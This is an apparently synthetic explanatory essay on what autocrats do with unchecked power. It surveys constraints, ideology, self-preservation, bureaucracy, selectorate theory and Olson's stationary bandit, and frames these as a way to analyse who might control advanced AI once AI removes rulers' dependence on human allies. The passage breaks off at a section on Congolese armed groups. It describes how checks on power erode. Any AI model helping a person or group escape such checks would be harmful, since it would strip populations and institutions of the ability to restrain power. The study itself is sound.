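# What rulers do with unchecked power: ideology, self-preservation and bureaucracy, and what they suggest about control of advanced AI

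## What unchecked power is, and three explanations of how rulers use it

An autocrat, or dictator, is a ruler whom voters cannot remove through genuinely contested elections. The definition covers presidents who rig the vote, generals who took office in a coup, leaders of the only legal party and kings who govern. More than four billion people, in over 40% of the world's countries, live under authoritarian regimes, according to Aarhus University's research project notice *Dictator in crisis*.

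The Polity IV Project's *Dataset Users' Manual*, the guide to a widely used dataset on forms of government, separates how rulers hold office from what they do with it. It defines autocracy by restricted political competition, selection of the chief executive within the elite and few institutional constraints. It treats heavy state direction of society and the economy as a matter of ideology and choice, not as part of the definition. Autocrats have used their position to build industries, empty treasuries, kill large parts of their own populations and, occasionally, hand power back. Anyone dealing with a particular autocrat needs some idea of which to expect. There are three competing explanations: the ruler acts on beliefs about how society should be, the ruler does what staying in power requires, or the regime's conduct comes largely from the officials who carry out the orders.

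### Constraints and their limits

A constraint is anything that stops a ruler from doing something or makes the ruler suffer for it. Rivals, soldiers, officials, courts, taxpayers and foreign powers can all impose constraints. Polity IV's *Executive Constraints Concept*, which explains how coders score countries on these constraints, calls the bodies that impose them "accountability groups". In Western democracies these are usually legislatures. Elsewhere they may be the ruling party, a council of nobles, the army or a strong judiciary. Coders place each country on a seven-category scale, and the lowest category, "unlimited authority", means that the executive faces no regular limits. Irregular limits such as coups and assassinations don't count, so a ruler in the lowest category can still have reason to fear them.

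Unchecked power is a stricter idea, meaning that no person or body can block, punish or remove the ruler. Real rulers only approach it. Svolik points out in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) that dictators rarely control enough resources to govern alone, so they rule with allies such as party figures, traditional elites and the generals in charge of repression. Svolik calls the few rulers whose inner circle can no longer credibly threaten them established autocrats, while contested autocrats still face the threat of rebellion by their allies. But even established autocrats can lose power in other ways. Among Svolik's examples, a foreign invasion removed Saddam Hussein, a popular uprising removed Muammar Qaddafi, and a stroke ended Stalin's rule. Unchecked power is therefore a limiting case, useful for working out what would follow if the last constraint went, but not a description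 of an actual government.

Rulers who are secure in office are not always obeyed, either. Even with no rivals left, they may set a harvest target that no ministry can meet, or send out an arrest list that local police quietly add names to or ignore.

Which constraints a ruler faces depends partly on the kind of autocracy. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, classified 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. They looked at whose interests have a voice in the small group that makes the main decisions, and at how far that group can restrain the dictator. The main kinds are these:

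- In a one-party regime, the leadership of a ruling party controls access to top posts and shapes policy.
- In a military regime, officers rule as an institution, and the head of the junta has to keep fellow officers on side.
- Under personalist rule, one person decides policy and appointments, and neither a strong party nor a unified army stands in the way.
- In a monarchy, power passes within a ruling family, and relatives and senior advisers are the likeliest people to object.

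A junta and a personalist dictatorship can have the same formal institutions and the same number of essential supporters. Geddes and colleagues still classify them separately, because the officers around a junta's leader are more able to restrain that leader.

### Three meanings of "ideology"

Disputes about whether a ruler is "ideological" often go wrong because people use the word in different senses. Sincere ideology is a view of how society should be that the ruler holds and would make sacrifices to act on. Stated ideology is the doctrine a regime proclaims in its constitution, schoolbooks and speeches, whether or not the ruler believes it. Ideology is used as a tool when a ruler promotes a doctrine because it wins loyalty, justifies obedience or identifies enemies.

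A ruler can believe a doctrine and also find it useful. Evidence that the doctrine helps the regime survive, or that the ruler has recited it for thirty years, therefore doesn't show whether the ruler believes it. Thorsen, a political scientist whose 2020 dissertation at Aarhus University studied dictators' motives, notes that the classic writing on totalitarianism gave ideology great weight, but often treated it more as a means of keeping power than as something rulers believed.

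Thorsen uses "ideology" in the sense of belief, to mean a person's ideas of a good and just world that reach beyond their own family and friends. Someone with such ideas need not be benevolent. An exclusionary ideology denies some group a rightful place in society, and a ruler who sincerely holds one may do more harm than a thief would. A ruler can also be both ideological and pragmatic, since pragmatism concerns means. One who scraps a failed farm policy and borrows a neighbouring country's may have kept the same idea of a good society throughout.

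### What each explanation predicts

A ruler driven mainly by sincere ideology is policy-seeking and uses power chiefly to carry out certain aims, good or bad. One driven mainly by self-preservation is office-seeking and cares most about keeping power and wealth. Office-seekers differ in what they want. Thorsen cites the economist Ronald Wintrobe's distinction between the "tinpot" dictator, who takes only as much power as he needs to stay in office and puts the remaining money into palaces and Swiss bank accounts, and the "totalitarian", who keeps maximising power over the population.

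The remaining explanation emphasises the apparatus, meaning the officials, police, soldiers and party workers who carry out orders. Bureaucratic inertia is the apparatus's tendency to follow its own routines and interests, such as careers and budgets, whatever the ruler wants. Organised bodies can also influence policy from the top. Geddes and colleagues expect organised groups in the leadership to have more influence than unorganised ones, and in many dictatorships the army and the ruling party are the best organised. Where this explanation holds, a signed decree is weak evidence of what the ruler wanted.

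The explanations are only useful to a forecaster where they disagree. On four questions they do.

| Question | Sincere ideology | Self-preservation | The apparatus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does the ruler harm? | People whom the doctrine excludes, even if they threaten nobody | Rivals, disloyal allies and anyone who could organise a revolt | Whoever officials' routines, targets and career hopes lead them to |
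| What does the ruler spend on? | The cause, even when it loses money or support | Key supporters and security first, then luxury or more power | Existing agencies, posts and programmes |
| When does the ruler give way? | On means, when they fail; on the aim itself, only when office is at stake | As soon as yielding costs less than resisting | When officials stall or cannot deliver; practice may change little after a concession |
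| What happens once threats disappear? | The ruler pursues the cause harder | The ruler pays less for support and takes more wealth or power | Much the same as before |

Self-interested and ideological rulers differ perhaps most clearly in how they treat people who pose no threat. On Thorsen's account, a self-interested ruler represses only when he expects the gain in security to outweigh the disadvantages to himself, though he gives no weight to the victims' suffering. For a believer in an exclusionary doctrine, controlling, expelling or killing the excluded group is part of the programme, so the violence can continue even when it brings no security. A believer whose doctrine includes everyone has a moral reason to hold back, and Thorsen expects the least violence from this kind of ruler.

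A ruler's conduct usually reflects a mix of ideology, self-preservation and bureaucracy. In a purge, for example, doctrine may determine who is targeted, fear of a coup may determine when it starts, and local officials trying to impress leaders in the capital may determine how many people are purged. So the question is which part of a ruler's conduct each explanation accounts for.

Results alone rarely show which explanation fits a ruler. Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and Julius Nyerere of Tanzania both presided over economic ruin. *Leopold II and the Selectorate* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) places Mobutu among the autocrats who simply looted the state. Nyerere was a socialist with an inclusive creed, and Thorsen credits him with uniting the nation even while devastating it economically. An observer who had only the national accounts might have classed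 the two together. They differed in how they treated public money and in how they left office. Nyerere gave up the presidency in 1985, while rebels drove Mobutu out in 1997.

### Why a ruler's aims matter more as constraints weaken

Most comparative research on dictatorship explains what rulers do by what they must do to stay in power. Every ruler needs to keep their office, whatever they want to use it for, and supporters can defect to a rival. So the ruler has to give supporters enough, in money or policy, to keep them loyal, and much of what a government does follows from this. In selectorate theory, the best-known version, how much the ruler must give depends on how many supporters they need and how large the pool is from which those supporters come.

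What remains after the ruler has paid is discretion, the resources and choices that staying in power does not use up:

discretion = total resources − price of staying in power

Suppose, for illustration, that a state has revenue of 100 and strong rivals force its ruler to spend 95 on keeping support. The need to survive then explains nearly all the spending, and a selfless ruler and a corrupt one would have almost the same budget. If the rivals weaken and the cost of support falls to 40, survival still explains that 40, but the ruler could spend the other 60 on villas, vaccination or a war of conquest, and the theory can't predict which without an added assumption about what the ruler wants. Unchecked power is the limiting case, in which keeping support costs nothing. The need to survive then determines none of the spending, and the ruler's own aims determine how the ruler uses whatever the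 state can deliver.

Survival theorists accept this step. Bueno de Mesquita, who helped build selectorate theory, writes that a ruler who needs only a small coalition from a large pool can steal the surplus, save it against future threats, experiment with pet projects or, if civic-minded, spend it on good works. Thorsen argues that if autocrats have more discretion than any other leaders, their motives should matter more too, yet most models assume from the start that they are self-interested. Much of the old debate about whether dictatorship helps or harms economic growth also depends on unstated assumptions about what the ruler wants. Scholars who think it harms growth tend to picture a ruler who takes wealth for himself because nobody can stop him, while those who think it can help picture one who invests for the long term without pressure from voters.

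Defenders of the survival explanation can reasonably reply that threats hardly ever fall to zero, and that a frightened ruler can put any surplus into guards, informers and a war chest. Survival would then still explain that ruler's spending long after the last serious rival has gone. This is possible, but it depends on how frightened the ruler is and how much security the ruler thinks is enough, which are facts about the person. The theory of constraints also doesn't supply Bueno de Mesquita's doubt that many autocrats are civic-minded, or the further complaint that most civic-minded autocrats have bad ideas about public welfare, because both are claims about rulers' aims and beliefs.

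Limited evidence from leaders' time in office fits the survival account. In *Political Life Cycles*, Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita (2024) modeled leaders' tenure, tested the model, and found that total benefits, public goods and freedoms all decline the longer a leader stays, while private rewards such as opportunities for corruption make up a growing share of benefits. We would expect rulers to give less in return for support as their hold on office grows firmer. What they do with the resources they save is a separate question, and years in office are only a rough measure of how secure a ruler is.

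The argument applies to self-preservation but not to bureaucracy. A ruler who gets rid of rivals can stay in power more easily but still needs people to collect the grain and guard the prisons. When threats fade, the ruler still has aims and still must rely on other people to pursue them.

### Why motives are hard to read

Rulers with opposite motives behave much alike under threat. Thorsen explains this with diminishing marginal utility, the standard economic idea that the more of something a person has, the less a bit more of it is worth. A ruler who cares about both personal safety and a cause will spend on the cause when safe. When a coup looms, the ruler still cares about the cause just as much, but spends the next unit of money or effort on guards and generals because it is worth more as protection.

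The threat has two parts, the chance of losing office and how bad the loss would be. A leader voted out in a democracy can usually retire on a pension, but a fallen dictator may face prison, exile or death, and the risk grows with each act of violence the dictator commits. A believer also needs office to carry out the programme. Believers and looters would therefore both cling to power, buy off officers and jail rivals, so these actions are weak evidence of motive.

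Kind acts are no easier to interpret, because economic growth, land reform and welfare spending may come from conviction but also win support. Bueno de Mesquita writes that democratic leaders must act as if they were civic-minded, and that whether they really are "cannot easily be discerned". New autocrats have a reason to imitate them, because in their first year or two they are more likely to be removed than democratic leaders are. Those who stay in power longer are, in Bueno de Mesquita's word, "liberated" to show what they really want, so good conduct in their first year is poor evidence of how autocrats will rule later.

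Rulers can change their conduct dramatically without changing what they want. Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe grew much worse in office, while Jerry Rawlings of Ghana grew much better. *Dictators Walking the Mogadishu Line* (Larcom, Sarr and Willems, 2020) shows that both kinds of change can result from rational behaviour. Thorsen accepts that power may also change what rulers want, as they lose touch with the people they once fought for. To tell which explanation applies, an observer has to know what threats the ruler faced at the time.

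### The order of the steps

For this reason the judgement starts with constraints and comes to motives later. The steps run as follows:

1. Find out who can still block, punish or remove the ruler.
2. Work out what staying in power requires, and set aside the acts that this need explains without any help from belief.
3. Read the official ideology as a tool, asking what it does for the regime.
4. Test whether the ruler believes it, giving most weight to costly choices the ruler made when safe.
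5. Compare the verdict with how often dictators in general act on ideology.
6. Allow for the officials who carry out the orders.
7. Judge whether long rule has changed the ruler.

We can use the same order to analyze the people, companies and governments that might control advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most of the work for which rulers have needed skilled people. Allies, soldiers and officials constrain a ruler largely because the ruler needs them. We therefore start with which of these needs AI would remove, then consider whether the stated aims of AI companies and governments are believable, and only then attempt a forecast.

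## Finding out who can still stop the ruler

To judge how free a ruler is, an observer can start by listing everyone who might block, punish or remove that ruler. Most of the names can be found in a constitution and a few newspapers. Working out which of these people could really do it is harder, and the best evidence is usually what happened the last time they disagreed with the ruler.

| Who | How they can stop the ruler | What to find out |
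|---|---|---|
| Inner circle and ruling party | Outvote the ruler or organise a coup | Do they meet regularly, and who picks the members? |
| Army and security services | Arrest the ruler, or refuse to fire on a crowd | Who appoints the commanders? |
| Courts and legislature | Hold up or overturn decisions | Has the ruler ever obeyed a ruling or vote that hurt? |
| The public | Strike, protest or revolt | Can people organise outside the state? |
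| Foreign powers | Invade, impose sanctions or withdraw support | What does the ruler need from abroad? |

The power to block a ruler's decisions is worth recording separately from the power to remove the ruler, because someone may hold one without the other. A court with no troops may delay a decree for a year, and a garrison commander who could seize the palace overnight may have no say in the budget.

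### Threats from the public and from insiders

Svolik argues that a dictator faces two problems. The first, authoritarian control, is how to hold down the majority, whom the regime shuts out of power. The second, authoritarian power-sharing, is how to deal with the allies who help the dictator govern, roughly the people whom selectorate theorists call the winning coalition. In both cases, no independent authority can enforce a bargain between the dictator and the other side, and either side may end up using force. For example, if a president promises the generals a share of power and then breaks the promise, they have no court that can enforce it.

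In December 1989, after nearly a decade of shortages, riots broke out in the Romanian town of Timișoara. Nicolae Ceaușescu's government called a rally in Bucharest so that he could condemn the riots, but the crowd of about 100,000 turned on him. He promised higher salaries, then ordered the security forces to clear the square. When protests spread across the country, the army refused to keep using force, and within three days Ceaușescu was under arrest.

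Most dictators who lose power by force are removed by regime insiders. Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and could establish how 303 of them fell. Insiders removed 205, or 68%. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16. Svolik calls any forced removal by insiders a coup, whether or not soldiers took part, so the 205 include Nikita Khrushchev, whom Leonid Brezhnev replaced in 1964.

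The 68% is a share of forced exits only, because Svolik left out leaders who died naturally or who left through an election, a vote of a ruling body or a hereditary succession. The count also doesn't measure how much rulers had to fear from each group, because a ruler who expects a revolt will spend heavily on preventing it, and the data don't include revolts that never happened. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, dealt with this by estimating the risks of revolution and of a coup from facts such as the leader's health. They argue that leaders liberalise when the masses are the greater threat and tighten control when elites are. If they are right, the direction in which a ruler changes the political system is a clue to which group the ruler fears more.

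The two dangers also overlap. The Romanian crowd might have lost if the army had kept shooting, so an observer needs to ask both whether soldiers would start a coup and what they would do in a revolt.

### How rulers escape their allies

Svolik also explains how a contested autocrat becomes an established one, whom allies can no longer credibly threaten. Dictators are always tempted to take power from their allies, and only the allies' threat to replace them can effectively deter them. But rebels can never be sure of winning, and if they lose, they may face prison or death. A ruler can exploit that risk by taking a little power at a time.

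Suppose the allies lose something worth 10 to them each time the ruler grabs some power. A rebellion has a 60% chance of recovering whatever they have lost, but if it fails they lose another 50. Rebelling over a single grab offers an expected gain of 6 (60% of 10) against an expected loss of 20 (40% of 50), so they let it pass. After six grabs they have lost 60. If they had known at the start that they would lose this much, rebelling would have been worth the risk, with an expected gain of 36 against an expected loss of 20. But by now the ruler has put loyal officers in charge of the capital's garrison, and the chance of success may be down to 10%. The expected gain is then only 6, and the expected loss has risen to 45.

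Svolik expects few rulers to get this far, since any one of the grabs may provoke a rebellion, but he expects some to succeed in every kind of dictatorship. Fidel Castro, who ruled Cuba for half a century, is one example. The same ruler can also belong in both categories at different times, so a judgement about constraints needs a date. Historians of the Soviet Union distinguish Stalin before the purges from Stalin after them. Historians of China make a similar distinction for Mao, who took account of interests within the system until 1958 and overrode them afterwards.

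Secrecy helps the ruler, because allies may not notice a power grab until it is over. It can also harm both sides if allies mistake a harmless move for a power grab and rebel. Committees that meet regularly under fixed rules, such as China's Politburo Standing Committee or the junta in Augusto Pinochet's Chile, reduce both risks by letting members see what the ruler is doing. However, *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (Boix and Svolik, 2009) argues that sharing power through institutions works only while the allies can credibly threaten to rebel.

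Some of the people who can stop a ruler hold no office. PRI (2022), a public-radio outlet, summarises work by Leber and co-authors on the "old guard", long-serving figures whose patronage networks let them restrain a leader. Their power may be formal, as on a guardian council, or may rest on the personal loyalty of former subordinates. To use it, they usually need to trust one another and coordinate. The main case is China after Mao, where the elite reached a power-sharing agreement that lasted more than three decades, so constraints can return after an unconstrained ruler dies.

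### Measuring personalist rule

Geddes, Wright and Frantz classify a regime partly by how far the leading group can restrain the leader. Frantz sets out more concrete signs of personalist rule with a different co-author. Frantz and Ezrow (2011), in *The Politics of Dictatorship*, name the main instruments that leaders try to bring under their personal control:

- appointments to political posts
- policy
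- the security forces

Frantz and Ezrow also ask whether the elite can act as a group and whether it commands troops. Members of a single party or officer corps can bargain with the ruler together, whereas people the ruler has picked one by one tend to compete for favour. Elites who command troops can carry out a coup themselves, while those who don't have to persuade someone else to. Frantz and Ezrow therefore expect military rulers to be the easiest for their supporters to unseat, followed by the leaders of single-party regimes and then by personalist dictators.

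Carl Henrik Knutsen, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, gives a similar list in Science Norway's *This type of dictator is becoming more common*, and adds control of economic resources, a cult of personality and decisions made with a spouse or a few friends instead of a cabinet. In Nicaragua, for example, power lies with the couple Daniel Ortega and Rosario Murillo. Control over appointments and the security forces probably deserves the most weight, because it directly affects whether anyone could remove the ruler. A cult of personality, by contrast, could also form around a leader whose colleagues can still constrain him.

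A regime's label can hide changes during one ruler's time in office. *The Myth of the Benevolent Autocrat?* (Nyrup, 2020) compares the same autocrat at different times, using WhoGov, a dataset of cabinet members that can be used to track how many ministers keep their posts. It counts both a strong ruling elite and an organised civil society as constraints, and finds that only constrained autocrats faced consequences for presiding over a severe recession. This suggests checking whether the ruler has ever faced consequences for failure.

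Personalist rule is spreading, according to Knutsen, who in 2025 named Russia, Belarus, China, North Korea, Eritrea, Venezuela and Nicaragua as cases. China used to be a party dictatorship in which several leaders shared power, but Xi Jinping has taken personal control of the presidency, the army and the party leadership. Military dictatorships have become much rarer, though they survive in Myanmar and parts of West Africa. Knutsen gives no count of personalist regimes, so this is better evidence that personalist rule is spreading than of how much it has spread.

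Knutsen also says that personalist regimes collapse more often than other dictatorships, which seems to contradict Frantz and Ezrow's view that personalist leaders are the hardest to unseat. Much of the disagreement goes away once we separate the leader from the regime, because a personalist ruler may be safe from colleagues while the regime is fragile. Geddes and colleagues point out that when an autocrat loses power, someone from the same leadership group may take over and the regime may carry on. Argentina's regime survived in this way in 1981, when members of the junta ousted its leader, Roberto Viola, because he had opened talks with union leaders and brought civilians into the cabinet. A personalist ruler often leaves no party or junta that could take over, and Knutsen puts the chance that the whole regime collapses when such a ruler dies or loses office at more than 50%.

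### How much the individual ruler matters

If constraints matter as much as this first step assumes, replacing an unconstrained ruler should change a country more than replacing a constrained one. A simple before-and-after comparison can't test this, because leaders often lose power in bad times. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office from illness or accident, which rarely has anything to do with the state of the economy. Among 1,108 leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, they found 57 such deaths with usable growth figures. For each death, they compared average economic growth in the five years before with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

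Growth varies from one five-year period to the next anyway, so the question was whether it changed more than usual when a leader died. Jones and Olken calculated a ratio, J:

J = average across deaths of [(growth after − growth before)² ÷ the squared change expected from ordinary ups and downs]

If leaders made no difference, J would be about 1, and it came out at 1.31. From J they estimated the effect of "leader quality", which here means whatever it is about a leader that raises or lowers growth:

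effect of leader quality = σ × √((J − 1) ÷ T)

Here σ is the usual variation in annual growth, about 6 percentage points, and T is the length of each period, five years. The formula gives an effect of about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year for each standard deviation of leader quality, roughly the gap between an average leader and one who is better than five out of six. It assumes that successors are no more like the dead leader than anyone else. If they tend to be similar, the true effect is larger.

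Jones and Olken found an effect of 2.1 points a year for the 29 autocrats in the sample and detected none for the 22 leaders of democracies. The effect was strongest among autocrats who ruled without political parties, and Jones and Olken found none among those who ruled with parties. But the group without parties contains only nine deaths, so a few unusual countries could account for much of the result.

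Growth rose after some leaders' deaths and fell after others, and the average change was close to zero. In China, growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% afterwards. In Mozambique, it went from −7.7% under Samora Machel to 2.4% after his death. Jones and Olken found no effect in the poorest countries, and suggest that leaders of very weak states may have little influence.

Jones and Olken could only infer leaders' quality from growth. Ottinger and Voigtländer (2025), in *History's Masters*, tried to measure a specific trait, cognitive ability, in European monarchs from the tenth to the eighteenth century. Monarchs suit this purpose because most inherited the throne regardless of talent. Early in the twentieth century, the biologist Frederick Adams Woods had graded the rulers of 13 states as capable, incapable or in between, and also graded how well their states did. Across 339 reigns,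 the two grades are positively correlated. But Woods may have judged some monarchs capable because their states prospered.

To get round this, Ottinger and Voigtländer used inbreeding. Royal families married their relatives for centuries without knowing that this could harm their children's minds. Geneticists measure inbreeding as the chance that a person's two copies of a gene come from the same ancestor, which is 6.25% for the child of first cousins and 25% for the child of siblings. For Carlos II of Spain, who did not talk until he was four, the figure was 25.4%. His parents were uncle and niece, which would account for only 12.5%. The rest came from marriages between relatives in earlier generations. The figure for the far more capable Carlos III was 3.9%.

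For the 238 monarchs with the necessary records, the study used inbreeding to predict ability, then tested whether predicted ability explained how well the state did. A ruler one standard deviation more able raised the state's performance grade by 0.8 standard deviations. Over the reign, territory grew by 16% more and urban population by 14% more.

The method assumes that inbreeding affected states only through the ruler's abilities. If kings married cousins because their kingdoms were already in trouble, for instance, their inbred heirs might have done badly whatever their abilities. Ottinger and Voigtländer therefore repeated the test using only the inbreeding that came from marriages before the parents' generation, and got similar results. Inbreeding also affected traits such as emotional stability, but they estimate that about three-quarters of its effect came through intellect.

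They then scored the limits on each monarch's power year by year, on a seven-point scale modelled on Polity IV's. England's score, for example, falls from 5 to 1 in 1629, when Charles I began to govern without Parliament. A monarch's ability strongly affected borders and urban population when the monarch was unconstrained, but made almost no difference under constraints. In England, the state performed better under abler monarchs before 1600 but not afterwards. The researchers think this may be because Parliament grew stronger.

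Both pairs of researchers measured how countries performed, so we can't infer from their results what rulers wanted. The "leader quality" that Jones and Olken estimate could include talent, aims and the choice of advisers. A corrupt ruler who left businesses alone might score higher than a sincere reformer with a disastrous plan. The study of monarchs counts larger territory as success, although a clever king might not have wanted to expand. We also can't assume that because rulers affect growth, they affect violence too. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in armed conflict after leaders died, but wars are rare enough that their sample may have been too small to detect one.

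Nyrup finds that between 1950 and 2016, growth per person averaged 1.8% a year in autocracies and 2.4% in democracies. Growth also varied far more among autocracies, with a standard deviation of 7.7 percentage points against 4.6. Economic outcomes under a given autocrat were better when that autocrat was more constrained. These results give no reason to expect exceptional growth from a ruler who has just escaped control, even though autocracies occasionally achieve it.

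### Common mistakes in judging constraints

Observers often mistake formal offices for real checks. Many dictators create or adopt a party because it helps them stay in power, as Rafael Trujillo did in the Dominican Republic and the generals did in Brazil. Frantz and Ezrow warn that having a party in government doesn't make a regime party-based. They ask whether the party has independent power, a say in choosing the leader and a large part in handing out benefits to supporters. A party that has none of these should be counted as one of the ruler's tools, whatever its status under the constitution.

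Foreign constraints are easy to miss because they may not appear in any domestic law or institution. Foreign powers removed only 16 of the 303 rulers in Svolik's count, but they matter more for established autocrats, such as Saddam Hussein, whose allies can no longer remove them. Outsiders can also keep a ruler in place. Knutsen told Science Norway that Vladimir Putin's chances of staying in power would rise significantly if the United States reopened trade with Russia.

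A quiet elite is easy to mistake for a loyal one. Allies may be silent because they are content, frightened or planning a coup, or because they are so strong that the ruler avoids provoking them. Rulers also have trouble telling the difference. Frantz and Ezrow note that elites who depend entirely on the dictator hold back bad news for fear of reprisal. Pinochet believed that Chileans liked him, and in 1988 he held a referendum on whether he should stay in power. He lost heavily and had to step down.

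We learn more by watching what happens when a ruler does something that allies have good reason to resist, such as sacking a popular general or purging the party. Walter Ulbricht tried to strengthen his position in East Germany through purges and expulsions, but opposition from other party members limited his success, so he was clearly still under some constraint. If nobody resists the general's removal and the replacement has no support except the ruler's, the allies have probably lost their chance to stop the ruler.

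## Working out what staying in power requires

Once an observer knows who could remove a ruler, the next step is to estimate what the ruler must do to prevent it. Three models help. Selectorate theory covers payments to supporters, Mancur Olson's theory of the "stationary bandit" covers taxing the population, and Ronald Wintrobe's theory covers the choice between winning people's loyalty and repressing them. In their basic form, all three assume a ruler with no beliefs about how society should be, so an observer can use them to work out what such a ruler would do.

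### The price of supporters

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) sets out selectorate theory, in which a ruler's choices depend largely on two numbers. S is the size of the selectorate, everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. W is the size of the winning coalition, the smallest number of those people whose support the ruler needs. In a one-party state, S might be the members of the party and W a few dozen senior officials and generals.

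A ruler can reward supporters with private goods, such as bribes, monopolies and jobs, which go only to chosen people, or with public goods, such as fair courts, which benefit everyone. Suppose the ruler has $1,000, enough to buy a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. If the ruler depends on 10 supporters, each can get $100 and will prefer the cash. If the ruler depends on 100, each would get only $10 and would prefer the public good. A ruler who needs few supporters therefore has a reason to reward them with private goods, whatever the ruler thinks of the poor.

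A challenger can always offer the current ruler's supporters more than they are getting now, but can't credibly promise to keep rewarding them. New rulers find out whom they get on with best and build a lasting coalition from those people. The theory gives every member of the selectorate the same chance, W/S, of being included. The current ruler's supporters already have their places, so they will stay for less than a challenger offers.

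A simplified version of the model leaves out public goods and treats every dollar as equally valuable. The state has revenue R each year. The ruler pays out m, split equally among the W supporters, and keeps the rest. The discount factor d measures the supporters' patience. With d = 0.8, a supporter values $100 next year as much as $80 now, and an income of $1 a year for ever, starting this year, is worth 1 ÷ (1 − d), or $5.

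A supporter who stays gets m/W every year. One who defects gets R/W in the first year, since the challenger can offer to hand out the entire revenue, and from then on has a W/S chance of the ordinary payment:

value of staying = (m/W) ÷ (1 − d)

value of defecting = R/W + (W/S) × (m/W) × d ÷ (1 − d)

The ruler is safe if staying is worth at least as much as defecting. Setting the two equal and multiplying both sides by W(1 − d) gives m = (1 − d)R + d(W/S)m. Collecting the terms in m gives the smallest total payment that keeps supporters loyal:

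m = (1 − d)R ÷ (1 − dW/S)

With d = 0.8, the results are as follows:

| W/S | Share of revenue paid to supporters | Share left for the ruler |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 67% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% |

Take a country with revenue of $100 million, 100 essential supporters and a selectorate of 10,000. Each supporter receives about $202,000 a year. A challenger could offer each of them $1 million at once, followed by a 1% chance of a permanent place. Both offers are worth about $1,008,000 to the supporter, so the ruler can hold off a rival who offers five times as much. When W/S is 1, the new ruler would need everyone and could exclude nobody, so the current ruler has to match the challenger's full offer. (The full theory uses a different calculation when the coalition is more than half of the selectorate, so the last row is only the limit of this formula.)

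An observer rarely knows W or S exactly, but for most dictatorships precision matters little, because raising W/S from 1% to 10% hardly changes the price. The supporters' patience, d, matters more. If d falls to 0.5, the price at W/S = 0.01 rises from 20% of revenue to 50%, because supporters now care more about the challenger's immediate windfall than about years of secure income. Supporters who expect the regime to collapse soon would presumably demand more for the same reason.

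The size of the selectorate also helps explain why revolutionary rulers can be so secure. The tsars drew their senior officials largely from the nobility, so they had a limited choice of replacements. Stalin could promote almost any party member, including peasants' sons such as Khrushchev, so his subordinates knew he could easily replace them.

### What is left for the ruler

The ruler's discretion follows from the same quantities:

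R − m = dR(1 − W/S) ÷ (1 − dW/S)

In the example above, the ruler has almost $80 million a year left over. The theory doesn't specify how the ruler uses this money, because its mathematics includes only the value the ruler places on holding office and on the money itself. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that part of the money may be a reserve for buying back loyalty in a crisis, so an observer should subtract a reasonable reserve before treating the rest as evidence of what the ruler wants.

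Discretion also depends on where revenue comes from. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, added the threat of revolution to the model. Some public goods, such as a free press and freedom of assembly, make people more productive but also help them to organise a revolt. A ruler facing a revolt can cut these freedoms to make it less likely to succeed, or extend them so that fewer people want it. Cutting them shrinks the economy and tax revenue. A ruler with plenty of oil or foreign aid can bear that loss more easily and has more to lose by sharing power.

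The data fitted this prediction. When threatened by revolution, governments with such unearned income tended to cut public goods and become more authoritarian, while governments without it tended to provide more public goods and democratise. Ideology is therefore not needed to explain why an oil state cracks down during unrest, and a ruler who depends on taxes may liberalise without coming to believe in liberty.

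### When a selfish ruler protects the population

Selectorate theory is mainly about the people whose support a ruler needs to stay in office. Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, asked how a selfish ruler would treat everyone else. In 1920s China, the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed his territory heavily and had no claim to legitimacy, yet most people there apparently preferred him to roving bandits such as White Wolf, whose army he defeated. Olson's explanation was that a roving bandit takes everything and leaves, so nobody has a reason to produce much. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can collect more over time by taking only part of what people produce, because people then keep producing.

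Suppose a population produces 100 when untaxed and 100(1 − t) when the tax rate is t. Tax revenue is then 100t(1 − t). It peaks at a rate of 50%, where the ruler collects 25 from an output of 50. A rate of 80% would bring in only 16.

McGuire and Olson extended this argument in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (1996) to rulers who also earn an income in the market. Imagine a ruling group that receives one-fifth of all income left after tax. Its total income is:

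100t(1 − t) + 0.2 × 100(1 − t)²

The best tax rate for this group is 37.5%. The group collects slightly less tax, 23.4 instead of 25, but output rises from 50 to 62.5 and the group's market earnings rise from 5 to 7.8. Everyone else's income rises from 20 to about 31. If the group earned half of all after-tax income, its best rate in this example would be zero. McGuire and Olson proved more generally that a majority that earns a large enough share of market income will redistribute nothing to itself and provide the ideal level of public goods.

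The ruler in this model holds back only because output falls as taxes rise. If output fell half as fast, so that even a 100% tax only halved production, the ruler would collect the most by taking everything. A ruler who lives off oil wells run by foreign engineers is in roughly this position, and one whose machines do the population's work could be too.

The same reasoning applies to public services. A ruler who collects a third of any increase in national income will keep spending on roads or policing until the last dollar spent raises national income by only $3, because at that point the ruler just gets the dollar back. In the model, the ruler has no reason to pay for services that don't raise taxable income, such as care for people too old to work.

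Restraint also depends on how long the ruler expects to stay. Olson argued that a ruler gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would yield during the rest of the reign, so a ruler who expects to fall tomorrow has the same incentives as a roving bandit. If a herd is worth $1,000 and yields $100 a year in tax, a ruler who expects to last five years gains by taking it, while one who expects to last twenty gains more by leaving it alone.

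### Tests among armed groups in Congo

Researchers have tested Olson's ideas in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, where armed groups often govern villages that the state doesn't control. One group taxed more than 38,000 adults in 108 villages in 2017, and had a census, a legal system and an anthem.

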